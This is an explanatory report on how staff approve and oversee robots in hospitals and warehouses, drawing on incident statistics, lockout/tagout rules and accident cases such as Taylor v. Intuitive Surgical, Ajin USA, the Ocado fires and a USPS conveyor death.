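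Software can take over some of these requests. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* (2026) describes Relay robots that connect to a hospital's lifts and carry specimens between floors without an escort. The hospital then has to decide who gets priority in the lifts. If a robot is in the lift when a nurse arrives with a patient on a ventilator, she shouldn't have to use a touchscreen to make it leave. The hospital can program robots to yield the lift to beds, or reserve one lift for patients. It should make that choice once, in advance, instead of leaving it to whoever is standing at the doors.

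The delivery robot in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (2026) can travel at two metres a second, or ten metres in five seconds. A nurse who sees it heading for a patient in a corridor may have time to shout, but not to find a tablet and press "stop". The robot therefore has to detect the patient itself, and the hospital should set a lower speed near the wards.

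Who should respond to a stalled cart depends on what it is carrying. A porter can push a cart of meals out of the way. If the cart holds medicines, he may be allowed to move it but not open it, while the nurse who is allowed to open it can't leave her patients. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* covers a robot developed to carry radioactive materials in a cancer department. A passing porter shouldn't touch that one. The alert therefore needs to show the type of cargo and go to someone authorized to handle it.

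Nobody is holding the drugs while a robot cart moves them. American hospitals have to keep controlled drugs locked up and other medicines secure to qualify for Medicare payments. A pharmacy can avoid the hardest cases by keeping controlled drugs off its carts. For other medicines, the record of who handled them depends on how the cart's drawer unlocks. If each nurse uses her own badge, the log shows whose badge opened the drawer and when, but not what she took out. The log can't identify the nurse if the whole ward shares one code.

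The cart can also remove an informal check. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes a hospital where a TUG cut the average time from order to dispatch by 29.6% and saved the pharmacy an estimated $14,100 a year. But nurses resented having to sort the medicines and put them away on the wards, which technicians had done before. A technician who handled every item on the shelf had a fair chance of noticing one that didn't belong there, and the savings estimate probably doesn't include the loss of that check.

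### What a surgeon approves

Most surgical robots do nothing on their own, so they have no actions for staff to approve. With Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the best-known system, the surgeon moves a pair of controls at a console, and the instruments inside the patient copy her hand movements. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, using a scale that ends at full autonomy.

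| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 |
| 3 | Also draws up a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Acts with still less human involvement | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate samples and harvest hair follicles. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) uses a different scale and puts bone-milling robots at Level 4. A hospital learns more by asking what the robot will do next if the surgeon does nothing than by asking what level it is.

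Before a bone-milling robot starts cutting, the surgeon approves the plan and the registration. The plan sets the position of the implant and the bone to remove. She can study it at a desk, compare it with the scan and change it. In registration, the system matches the scan to the patient's leg. If the match is three millimetres out, the robot will cut in the wrong place even if the plan is perfect. She can test the match by touching known points on the bone with a probe and checking that the screen shows the probe at those points. This gives her independent evidence, which a porter looking at a frozen camera picture from a delivery robot does not have.

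Once the robot starts cutting bone in a knee operation, the surgeon's role is to watch and intervene if needed. She can stop the robot but cannot replace bone it has already removed. Stopping also carries risks, because the patient is under anaesthetic with an open knee. She can finish with ordinary instruments if she still has the skill. If a hospital trained surgeons only on the robot, they would have no good way to continue the operation after stopping it.

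Lee and colleagues point out that current robots control risk by having the surgeon review and choose the automated actions, and they doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026), a review of AI in chest surgery, reported no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. The FDA has nevertheless published draft guidance and planned a two-day workshop on evaluating systems that can act autonomously or at a distance (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 28 September 2026).

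### What the incident reports count

Surgical robots have the fullest public record of harm, because the FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, wrote software to extract the reports on surgical robots and checked its results by hand. Three smaller sets of reports cover more recent years:

- Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, examined hip-replacement robots in the FDA's data.
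- *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used FDA reports to train software that sorts them.
- *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (2026) covers joint-replacement robots in the Australian regulator's records.

| Study | Period | Reports | What they contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | 2000–2013 | 10,624 | 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries, 8,061 malfunctions |
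| Graefe and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 521 | 546 events, of which 304 were hardware failures during surgery |
| *Research on adverse event classification algorithm* | 2013–2023 | 4,568 | 2,084 with harm to a patient |
| *Failure modes* | 2012–2025 | 140 | 48 from 2025 alone |

From 2007 on, reported deaths and injuries stayed at around 83 per 100,000 robotic operations. The rate of all reports, including malfunctions, roughly doubled by 2013, to about 1,000 per 100,000. Since deaths and injuries didn't become more frequent, the increase may be due as much to more diligent reporting of malfunctions as to worse machines.

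Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because people don't report every incident. Another 160 reports described an injury but were filed as a malfunction or as "other". A report also doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm. They cite a study of 50 deaths and injuries in gynaecology, of which 65% had no direct connection with the robot, 21% involved operator error and 14% involved a technical failure.

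The 4,568 da Vinci reports can't be a full count for eleven years, since Alemzadeh and colleagues found more than 5,000 reports on surgical robots in 2013 alone. Healthcare services sent only three of the 140 Australian reports, and manufacturers and others in the industry sent the rest. National operation counts were available for just two of the years, so nobody can tell whether the jump in 2025 means more failures, more operations or more reports.

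None of these counts show whether approval works, because they include the errors that people missed but not the ones they caught. If a surgeon notices a bad registration and corrects it, nothing has gone wrong, so nobody files a report.

There is hardly any public record on delivery robots. *Collaborative Robotics* repeats a figure of more than 1.25 million deliveries by Moxi robots in over 25 hospitals by 2025, and warns that published evidence on mobile robots in clinical laboratories is sparse and often comes from pilots or vendors. The delivery figure shows that hospitals use the robots, but judging their safety would also require counts of collisions, blocked beds and lost medicines. Pharmacy robots are better documented than delivery robots but less well than surgical robots. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* found greater precision in preparing drugs, but this finding comes from studies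 of a few installations, not from a national count of errors.

### What a hospital has to do itself

Under US law, a hospital that learns of a death in which a medical device may have played a part must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It has the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The manufacturer must pass reports of deaths and serious injuries on to the FDA, along with any malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Manufacturers therefore send in most of the reports partly because the law routes hospitals' reports through them.

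Hospitals' reporting duties cover harm from user error as well as from device faults. If a surgeon approves a bad plan and the robot carries it out perfectly, the hospital still has to report the resulting injury and can't treat her approval as proof that the device played no part.

Hospitals must also keep their equipment safe and decide who may use a device, a process called credentialing. The leading case on how these duties relate to those of the surgeon and the manufacturer is *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (Washington Supreme Court, 2017).

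In September 2008, Dr Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center. According to the majority opinion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), Bildsten had done 80 to 100 such operations by open surgery. He had done two with the robot, both under supervision, which was all Harrison required. Two other hospitals in the state required three or four. Experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot.

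Taylor was the first patient on whom Bildsten used the robot without a supervisor. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose simple cases at first and to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or with previous surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor had an index of 39 and had had three such operations. Intuitive also warned that the patient had to be tilted steeply head-down, but Bildsten didn't do this because of Taylor's weight. During the operation Taylor's rectal wall tore. He suffered respiratory and kidney failure, was left incontinent and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

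The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital settled before trial. A jury then found for Intuitive, which argued that it had met its duty by warning the surgeon. American courts often accept that argument when a patient claims he wasn't warned, because the doctor is supposed to pass the warning on. The Washington court held that warning the surgeon doesn't satisfy the manufacturer's duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot. A surgeon isn't responsible for relaying warnings to the hospital, and the hospital needs those warnings to decide who may operate and under what conditions. The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial.

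On this reasoning, each party has a duty that the others can't perform for it. The manufacturer must warn both the surgeon and the buyer, the hospital must set the conditions for using the robot, and the surgeon must choose the patient. Intuitive's lawyer conceded that the hospital couldn't delegate its duty. The surgeon's carelessness doesn't excuse the hospital's lax rules, although the court allowed the jury to consider whether that carelessness was serious enough to cut off Intuitive's liability.

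The ruling has an obvious weakness, because Bildsten had been given all three warnings and went ahead anyway. A copy in the hospital's files would have helped Taylor only if the hospital had turned the warnings into a rule, for example that a surgeon's first ten unsupervised patients must meet the manufacturer's criteria. The state's hospital association sided with Intuitive and argued that a hospital isn't in the best position to choose a patient's procedure. That is true, but a hospital can bar a beginner from hard cases without overruling anyone's diagnosis. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the decision an outlier that courts elsewhere are unlikely to follow.

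A hospital that buys delivery carts could apply the same logic without waiting for a court. It should ask the manufacturer what the cart fails to detect, such as glass doors or a foot sticking out from a bed, and use the answer to decide where the cart may run and what a porter must know before releasing it.

### The rules that miss a delivery cart

A cart that only carries things doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so it generally isn't a medical device and the FDA doesn't review it before sale. If it knocks over a visitor, the device rules don't require the hospital to tell the FDA or the manufacturer. In Europe, a cart that uses AI only to choose its route also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

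Other laws cover parts of the problem. Workplace safety law applies if the cart injures a nurse, and some American states require hospitals to report serious harm to patients from falls or medication errors. But those reports describe what happened to the patient and may mention the cart only in passing. Staff usually record near misses only in the hospital's own incident system, if at all, so hospitals using the same model of cart may never learn about each other's problems with it.

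A hospital can close most of this gap in the purchase contract. The hospital can promise to report every collision, misdelivery and unexplained stop, and require the manufacturer to share the reports it gets from other customers. The hospital can also apply its own medical device rules to the carts and name a person who checks the brakes and sensors and can take a cart out of service.

### When the wrong ward's medicines arrive

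A hospital might use a cart with four locked boxes, each for a different ward, like the Chinese delivery robot described earlier. A pharmacy technician packs twelve infusion bags for Ward 3 and twelve for Ward 5, but puts each set in the other ward's box. She enters the destinations correctly, so the cart goes to Ward 5 and opens that ward's box. A nurse takes out the bags, presses "received" and puts them in the medicine room. That evening a colleague picks one up for a Mr Novak, whose surname matches the label, but the bag was meant for a different Mr Novak on Ward 3.

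| Point | Check that could have caught it | Who had the means |
|---|---|---|
| Packing | Scan each bag against the box | Pharmacy, if it has scanners linked to the cart |
| Arrival | Keep the box locked unless its contents match the ward | Manufacturer and hospital, by linking the cart to the medicine records |
| Handover | Read the ward on a label | The receiving nurse |
| Ward 3 | Ask why the bags haven't come | Ward 3's nurses, if they have a list of what to expect |
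| Bedside | Match the full name and number on the bag to the wristband | The nurse giving the drug, preferably with a scanner |

The receiving nurse could have caught this error in five seconds by reading one label, because all twelve bags belonged to Ward 3. It is fair to expect her to check, and to ask her afterwards why she didn't, provided the hospital had told her that "received" means the bags are for her ward and not just that the box is empty.

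If the technician had misplaced a single bag, the nurse would have had to read all twelve labels to find it, which takes a minute at five seconds each. Nurses with patients waiting will not do that reliably several times a shift. A scanner in the pharmacy would check each bag while the technician was handling it, and only the hospital can buy one. Disciplining the nurse would not make the next misplaced bag any less likely to get through.

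Manual checks at the bedside are unreliable. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, only 60% of participants noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the electronic record, and they completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. A working barcode scanner would stop a nurse at such a mismatch even if she was tired, unless she habitually overrode it.

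The earliest warning might come from a nurse on Ward 3, where twelve patients are missing their infusions. She has a strong reason to ring the pharmacy, but she may wait an hour because carts are often late. If the pharmacy had sent her a list with an arrival time, she would know sooner that something was wrong.

On most days, the Ward 5 nurse would notice the labels and carry the bags to Ward 3. She would probably not file a report, because nobody was hurt and she had already fixed the problem. The cart's log would list two successful deliveries, and the technician would keep packing the boxes the same way.

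## Warehouses: fault clearing, work pace and injury records

American warehouses keep fuller records of harm than hospitals do for their delivery carts, because employers must log nearly every work injury that needs more than first aid. These logs rarely include whether somebody had approved a robot's action just before the injury.

Amazon has the largest fleet. According to the company, it had about a million robots in more than 300 facilities in 2025. Most of them only move things. According to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), only a few thousand are arms that pick up goods or packages, although Amazon expects to more than double that number in 2026.

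### Fenced floors, shared floors and routing software

Each robot on a sortation floor takes one package at a time to the chute for its destination. Hercules, the drive unit that carries shelves on a storage floor, can lift up to 1,250 pounds. Amazon confines Hercules and the stronger Titan to areas that only authorised specialists may enter. Proteus, which takes carts of finished orders to the loading dock, shares open areas with staff and uses sensors to avoid them. When a reporter from Fortune (2024) toured a centre in Tennessee, dozens of robots were working without barriers, and they slowed down around workers and visitors.

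Robots behind a fence are dangerous mainly when somebody goes in, so a technician's decision to enter matters a great deal. On a shared floor, people are near the robots all day and nobody approves each encounter. If Proteus doesn't detect someone's foot, that person may have only their own reflexes to protect them.

Staff may soon direct some robots by talking to them. In June 2026, Tucson Post's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands* described a new Amazon robot that follows conversational instructions. An employer that uses one has to decide whose instructions it will follow. The employer should also record those instructions, or nobody will be able to tell after an accident whether the worker misspoke or the robot misinterpreted the instruction.

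On a floor with hundreds of robots, a few waiting robots can hold up many others. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes several models that forecast this traffic. Amazon says its DeepFleet system will cut travel time by 10%, but the paper tests only the forecasts. The model that best predicted positions was trained on about five million robot-hours of data. Its forecasts of robots' paths a minute ahead were off by an average of 8.7 metres.

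A technician who can see only a few feet across the warehouse floor can't enter it safely by predicting where the robots will go, so the robots have to keep away from her.

Amazon's Vulcan arm shows a safer way to involve people. Between January and March 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of the 5,157 picks it attempted. Huxiu reports that in about 19% of requests the software couldn't plan a pick and passed the item to a person. The shelf then had to make another trip, which can add to congestion, but the employee picked the item by hand and didn't have to approve any robot action.

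Managers are also getting advice from machines. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Project Eluna as an AI system meant to help site managers make better decisions. A manager who follows its advice without looking at the floor could make the same errors of commission as a technician. Blue Jay, the other system announced, coordinated several robotic arms, and Amazon had stopped using it in operations by February 2026. Technicians' knowledge of how a particular machine fails can therefore go out of date within months.

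### Four decisions that staff make

A technician who deals with a fault on a fenced floor usually makes up to four decisions. Machinery enforces a different part of each.

| Decision | What machinery enforces | What rests on the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the floor | Robots near an active vest slow down, change route or stop | Wearing the vest, waiting for its light, telling colleagues |
| Clear a jam | A padlock keeps the power off once somebody has fitted it | Recognising that the job needs a lock, fitting it and testing it |
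| Override a stop | On a properly designed machine, releasing the stop button doesn't restart it | Finding out why it stopped and whether anyone is in the way |
| Return the robot to service | The machine stays off until the lock is gone | Checking the repair, the tools and everyone's position |

Amazon has already automated part of the decision about where robots must avoid workers. Victor Tangermann, writing for Futurism, quotes an Amazon executive who explained that staff used to mark the grid cells where they would be working so that the traffic software could route robots around them. A technician who marked one row and walked into the next could be in a robot's path. SlashGear's *Amazon worker vests let robots know when to slow down* reports that technicians wearing the vest no longer have to mark where they will be working.

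A worker can still forget her vest or misread its light. If she does, the Hercules robot's forward-facing camera, which distinguishes people from shelves, gives her some protection. Other people may also be on the floor. At one Californian centre, a technician told Amazon that he was one of 25 to 30 people on his shift who wore a vest.

Clearing a jam calls for a finer judgement. If a bottle has fallen on the floor, the technician only needs the robots to stay away while she picks it up. If a strap is wound around a wheel, her fingers go inside a machine that could move, and the American lockout/tagout rule generally applies. For a drive unit, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

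1. She tells the people who work with the robot that she is shutting it down.
2. She switches it off and disconnects it from its battery.
3. She fits her own padlock, with a tag that carries her name, so that nobody else can reconnect it.
4. She releases or blocks any stored energy. A robot holding up a loaded shelf has a good deal, because the shelf can drop.
5. She tries to start the robot, to confirm that it can't move.

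The padlock protects her even if a colleague is tired, impatient or sure that she has left. But it works only if she fits it, and she may be tempted not to for a ten-second job. The rule has an exception for minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production, as long as other measures protect the worker effectively. A manager who argues that jams are routine because they happen all day must also show that those other measures work.

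A robotics vest can't replace the padlock that keeps a robot's power off while a worker reaches into it. The lockout rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) doesn't count push buttons, selector switches and other control circuits as isolating a machine, because a control circuit can fail or somebody else can operate it. The vest is a sensible precaution against passing robots, but it doesn't protect the worker from the robot she has her hand in, which still has power. In 2019, OSHA asked for evidence on whether newer control circuits could be safe enough, and on how the rule should deal with robots.

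Workers can easily override a robot's stop without checking that it is safe to do so. Safety standards for emergency stops require a separate action to restart the machine after someone releases the button, which gives the worker a moment to look around. But if a robot stops at the same scuffed floor marker forty times a week, workers will learn to reset it without looking, even though the next stop may be for a person. Telling them to take each stop seriously won't help for long. Their employer can count the stops at each location to find the scuffed marker and replace it.

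Before a locked-out robot goes back to work, the technician has to remove her tools, check that colleagues are clear and tell them that the power is coming back. Then she takes off her own lock. If she has gone home with the key, her manager may remove the lock only after confirming that she has left the site and making a reasonable effort to reach her. He must make sure she knows it has been removed before she starts work again. These rules protect people near the robot when it restarts, but they don't protect anyone from a bad repair. The routing software will send a robot with a weak brake across the whole floor, past technicians who never saw the fault. An employer could test each repaired robot on an empty strip before the software assigns it a shelf to carry.

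### Which standards apply to which robots

Robot arms and robots that drive have separate safety standards. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that the first part of the international standard for arms is for manufacturers and the second is for integrators, the companies that install robots in a workplace. The United States has adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. According to ANSI, which oversees American standards, the new edition has 374 pages and replaced a 162-page edition from 2012.

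| Standard | What it covers | Whom it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robot arms | Manufacturers |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Installed robots and robot cells | Integrators |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | The same two parts, for the United States, with a third part on use | Manufacturers, integrators and users |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks | Manufacturers, and those who prepare the site |
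| ANSI/RIA R15.08-1:2020 and ANSI/A3 R15.08-2:2023 | Industrial mobile robots and their installation | Manufacturers and integrators |

The Association for Advancing Automation's *New ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 American National Standard for Industrial Robot Safety Now Available* offered the first two parts of the standard for sale while the third, which is for users, was still to come. This order makes some sense, because a manufacturer can remove a hazard that a user can only warn about. But a deployer that gives technicians too little time to clear a fault can undo the safety benefits of a good design.

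These standards are voluntary in the United States, though OSHA can cite one as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. Amazon calls itself the world's largest manufacturer and operator of mobile robots, so unlike most deployers, it can't tell an inspector that another company chose the vest's light or the position of a stop button.

### Fewer severe injuries and more strains

The best-known study of robots and injuries in warehouses is more about the pace of work than approvals. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon's robotic centres with its conventional ones and found that robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The study drew partly on records from more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*.

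George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) distinguishes severe from non-severe injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, made employees miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no missed work, though a worker could suffer from one for months.

The percentages alone don't show whether robots raised or lowered total injuries, because that depends on what share of injuries were severe beforehand. If a conventional centre had 100 injuries and half were severe, the total with robots would be about 119 (30 severe and 89 non-severe). The total would fall only if more than about two-thirds of the original injuries were severe.

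Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to faster work. That fits how robots change the job. A picker who no longer walks between shelves is spared much of the lifting, but she makes the same few movements all day without the breaks that walking gave her arms and back. George Mason University reports that the rise in injuries was especially sharp around the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Staff at robotic centres found the work less exhausting, but some described targets two or three times as high as those at conventional centres.

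The posts are weaker evidence than the injury records, since nobody verified them and contented workers may post less. The comparison between sites is also limited because Amazon didn't choose its robotic sites at random, so they may differ from the others in age, size or staffing. They may also treat injured employees differently. If managers at robotic centres more often gave a worker with a bad back a light job instead of sending her home, her injury would be recorded as non-severe even though it was just as painful. The two percentages can't rule this out, although the seasonal peaks fit the explanation about pace better.

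The study can't show whether staff approval of robot actions works, because it doesn't count how many robot faults technicians cleared or how many restarts they got wrong. It counts injuries, most of which probably happened to people picking and stowing goods. A technician struck after a careless restart would be one severe injury among a great many falls and fractures. Severe injuries could fall by 40% because robots took over heavy lifting, even if approvals got worse.

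Some workers said in the posts that the repetitive routine made them "zone out", which bears on approval. A picker in that state is less likely to notice that a robot has dropped something or is behaving oddly, and her employer may be counting on her to report it.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon argues that its injury rates have fallen while its robot fleet has grown. It reports that between 2019 and 2025 its recordable injury rate fell by 43% worldwide, and its rate of injuries causing lost work time fell by 70%. In American warehousing the rates fell by 39% and 79%, though the lost-time rate didn't improve in 2025. The company also says that its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites in 2022. GeekWire put the difference at 15% for recordable injuries and 18% for lost-time injuries.

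Critics cite very different numbers.

| Source | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | Partly 2016–2019 | Robotic and conventional Amazon centres | 40% fewer severe injuries, 77% more non-severe |
| Amazon | 2022 | Robotic and other Amazon sites | Recordable rate 15% lower, lost-time rate 18% lower |
| Amazon | 2019–2025 | All its sites over time | Recordable rate down 43%, lost-time rate down 70% |
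| Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025) | 2024 | Amazon's warehouses and other companies' | 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, against 3.0 |

Only the first two rows compare sites with and without robots. Amazon's figures for 2022 conflict with an increase in total injuries at robotic sites, but they cover only one year, and outsiders can't tell whether robots explain the difference without details of the sites. Amazon may also have improved its robotic centres after 2019. The worldwide figures combine robotic and conventional sites, so they can't show whether robots affect injuries.

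The word "serious" causes some of the confusion. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, counted 6.0 injuries of any kind per 100 Amazon workers in 2024, of which 5.9 were serious. Because its "serious" category covers nearly every recorded injury, it must include many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. This helps explain why Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reported such a bad result from internal records, while the later study found fewer severe injuries at robotic centres. Amazon disputed the journalists' use of "serious injury" and said the time it gives people to recover had inflated the numbers.

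Amazon's preferred measure has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't count injuries that lead to lighter duties as lost time. The Nation (2024) reports a rate of 5.1 such injuries per 100 employees at Amazon, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. Amazon replied that reporting categories are subjective and that competitors use different codes. That may be right, but it is also a reason to be careful with Amazon's own comparisons.

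The choice of years matters too. The union coalition measures from 2020 and finds that injuries fell only from 6.6 per 100 workers to 6.0 by 2024. Amazon measures from 2019 and includes 2025. Both can be correct if rates dropped sharply at the start and end of Amazon's longer period. According to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), the US Senate's health and labour committee compared Amazon with the rest of the industry instead, and concluded in December 2024 that its warehouses had 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023.

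Injury records also depend on workers reporting incidents. Marketplace (2020) describes a warehouse that offered pizza parties for a run of shifts without incidents, which one employee saw as a reward for keeping quiet. Amazon denies underreporting and told Fortune (2024) that OSHA had examined its internal notes for nearly six months and found no intentional or systemic errors. Even so, an employer that wants to learn about near misses with robots shouldn't reward a shift for reporting none.

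### What a stop costs when the pace is high

In the checking model, an approver who faces a penalty for stopping a robot has a reason to let it run. Amazon's records make it easy to see who has slowed down. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers' experiences, describes how employees scan their badges at the start of a shift, then items and containers as they work. Software uses these scans to calculate each worker's productivity rate, and workers are aware of it all day.

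Suppose a picker at a conventional centre handles 100 items an hour and one at a robotic centre handles 300. During a ten-minute stop, the first falls about 17 items behind and the second falls 50 behind. If a technician closes part of a robotic floor for ten minutes and five pickers have to wait for shelves, together they fall 250 items behind. The technician's own rate may not fall, but five colleagues and their manager want her to hurry. The pressure is greatest during sales, when floors are also busiest.

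Amazon says that under its "Safe to Go" approach, employees may speak up, slow down or stop work if something doesn't feel right. It reports that it carried out 10.4 million safety inspections in 2025 and that more than 200,000 employees submitted safety suggestions. But it gives no figures for how often employees stopped work or what happened to their productivity rates afterwards. Stopping a floor during Prime Day could be much riskier for a worker than making a suggestion about lighting, so the number of suggestions is weak evidence of whether staff feel able to stop work.

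Amazon, or any other operator, could use data it already has to check whether a faster pace discourages staff from stopping work over faults. It could compare the number of stops per thousand hours in a quiet week and a sale week. Busier floors should produce more faults, so if stops fall when the pace rises, staff are probably ignoring some of them. The company could then check whether people who stopped work got worse shifts or more warnings in the following month.

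Some states have tried to reduce the penalty workers face for stopping. California's law on warehouse quotas, in force since 2022, forbids quotas that keep employees from following safety rules, and counts the time they spend following those rules as productive. A technician who takes four minutes to lock out a robot should therefore not be penalized for the lost time. The law gives less protection to a picker who stops work on a hunch and turns out to be wrong. A stop rule most needs to protect her, because people who are penalized for mistaken stops will wait until they're certain.

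Regulators have also acted against the pace of work. GeekWire reported that Washington State cited a fourth Amazon facility for making employees lift and repeat movements so fast that they risked injury. In December 2024, Amazon agreed with the US Department of Labor to strengthen its ergonomic protections, although IBTimes UK notes that the settlement didn't establish that robots had caused the strain or that Amazon was liable.

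Both measures treat pace as something the employer sets. Thomas Kochan, an industrial relations scholar at MIT quoted by OnLabor, wants companies to design the technology and the work together, with workers involved from the start. On a robotic floor, companies would then decide how many minutes a technician needs to clear a jam safely before they set how many shelves an hour the floor should deliver.

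### Deaths and injuries around robots

Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen identified 77 accidents in OSHA's reports of severe injuries, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. Neither count shows that mobile robots are safer, because far fewer of them existed for most of those years.

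The counts suggest that the people most exposed to a robot are those who go in to fix it. The number of these workers will rise as fleets grow. Amazon says its newest centre, in Louisiana, needs 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering.

The clearest test of who had the duty is an accident at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. In June 2016 a robot cell there stopped because of a fault. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker, went in with colleagues to clear it, and nobody locked out the power. The robot restarted and crushed her. An investigator who looked only at the workers' conduct could have written that they broke a basic rule.

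OSHA accused the employer, Ajin, of letting people enter the cell without securing the power and of failing to provide locks. It proposed penalties of about $2.5 million for Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a criminal charge of wilfully breaking the lockout rule. It was fined $500,000 and had to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. Penalising Elsea's colleagues would have made little sense if they had no locks to fit.

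If Ajin had supplied locks, trained its staff and enforced the rule, it might have been able to plead employee misconduct. The case puts the duty on the employer to make lockout possible and normal, but it doesn't relieve a technician of responsibility if she has a lock and doesn't use it.

In other accidents, nobody had approved the machine's action. On 5 December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, a concentrated form of pepper spray. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' financial disclosures, records that 24 workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and 30 more received treatment at the scene. Amazon mentioned no AI harm in its annual filings immediately before and after the accident.

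A technician could hardly have prevented that by watching the robots more closely. The useful decisions came much earlier, when the company chose where to store pressurised cans and how to package them. If a can had already fallen onto a robot's route, an alert and a quick stop might have helped, but only if a camera had detected it.

### Two fires at Ocado

Ocado, a British online grocer, has warehouses where robots drive across the top of a large grid and lift crates from stacks below. In February 2019, an electrical fault in a charging unit at its Andover warehouse set fire to a robot's plastic lid. The fire burned for days and destroyed the building. In July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Erith, in south-east London, and started a fire. Ocado evacuated about 800 people, and firefighters contained the fire, which damaged only a small part of the grid.

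The two fires resulted from problems with charging equipment, materials and traffic control, and neither began with a worker's approval. Those problems are all matters for Ocado, which both designs and runs the robots.

When someone sees smoke, staff can stop the grid, fight the fire, evacuate the building or call the fire service, and they may disagree about what to do first. The layout makes a wrong choice more likely, because a burning robot can be far from the edge of the grid, above stacks full of plastic crates and packaging. Stopping the grid also stops every order in the building. An employee who expects to answer for a false alarm has a reason to check again before stopping it, which gives a fire more time to spread.

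When there is smoke, the careful choice for an approver is to act before checking, whereas with most robot requests it is to wait and check. An operator can make this easier by letting anyone stop the grid and call the fire service without a manager's permission, and by promising not to count false alarms against them. Better still, heat detectors could cut the power automatically, leaving staff free to get out.

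### A conveyor death at the Postal Service

The next case is the death of Nicholas John Acker, who was found trapped in a conveyor system at a US Postal Service distribution centre in Allen Park, Michigan, on 8 November 2025. A conveyor, like a robot, must be isolated before anyone works on it. CBS News' *USPS fined amid investigation into worker's death at Michigan distribution center* (2026) reports that OSHA issued five citations, all to the Postal Service.

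The citations match the decisions that a robot technician makes, except that each describes something the employer had failed to arrange:

- The Postal Service hadn't inspected the conveyors' lockout procedures at least once a year or reviewed each authorised worker's duties.
- It hadn't made sure that workers who were authorised to repair equipment had lockout training.
- Maintenance staff worked on a conveyor without a group lockout device, which lets each member of a team attach a lock so that the machine stays off until the last person has finished.
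- It hadn't made sure that staff followed procedures when shifts or workers changed.
- It hadn't made sure that they followed the power-isolation procedures during maintenance.

The citations show what an inspector looks for, but they don't prove that any one of these failures killed Acker, and some concern maintenance work on another conveyor. Even if a supervisor had signed every restart, the training and the group lock would still have been missing.

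OSHA set the fines at $66,250 and later reduced them to $26,481, although the case was still open when CBS News reported on it. The lower sum is about six months' pay for one technician at $24 an hour, so it is a weak incentive for an organisation the size of the Postal Service.
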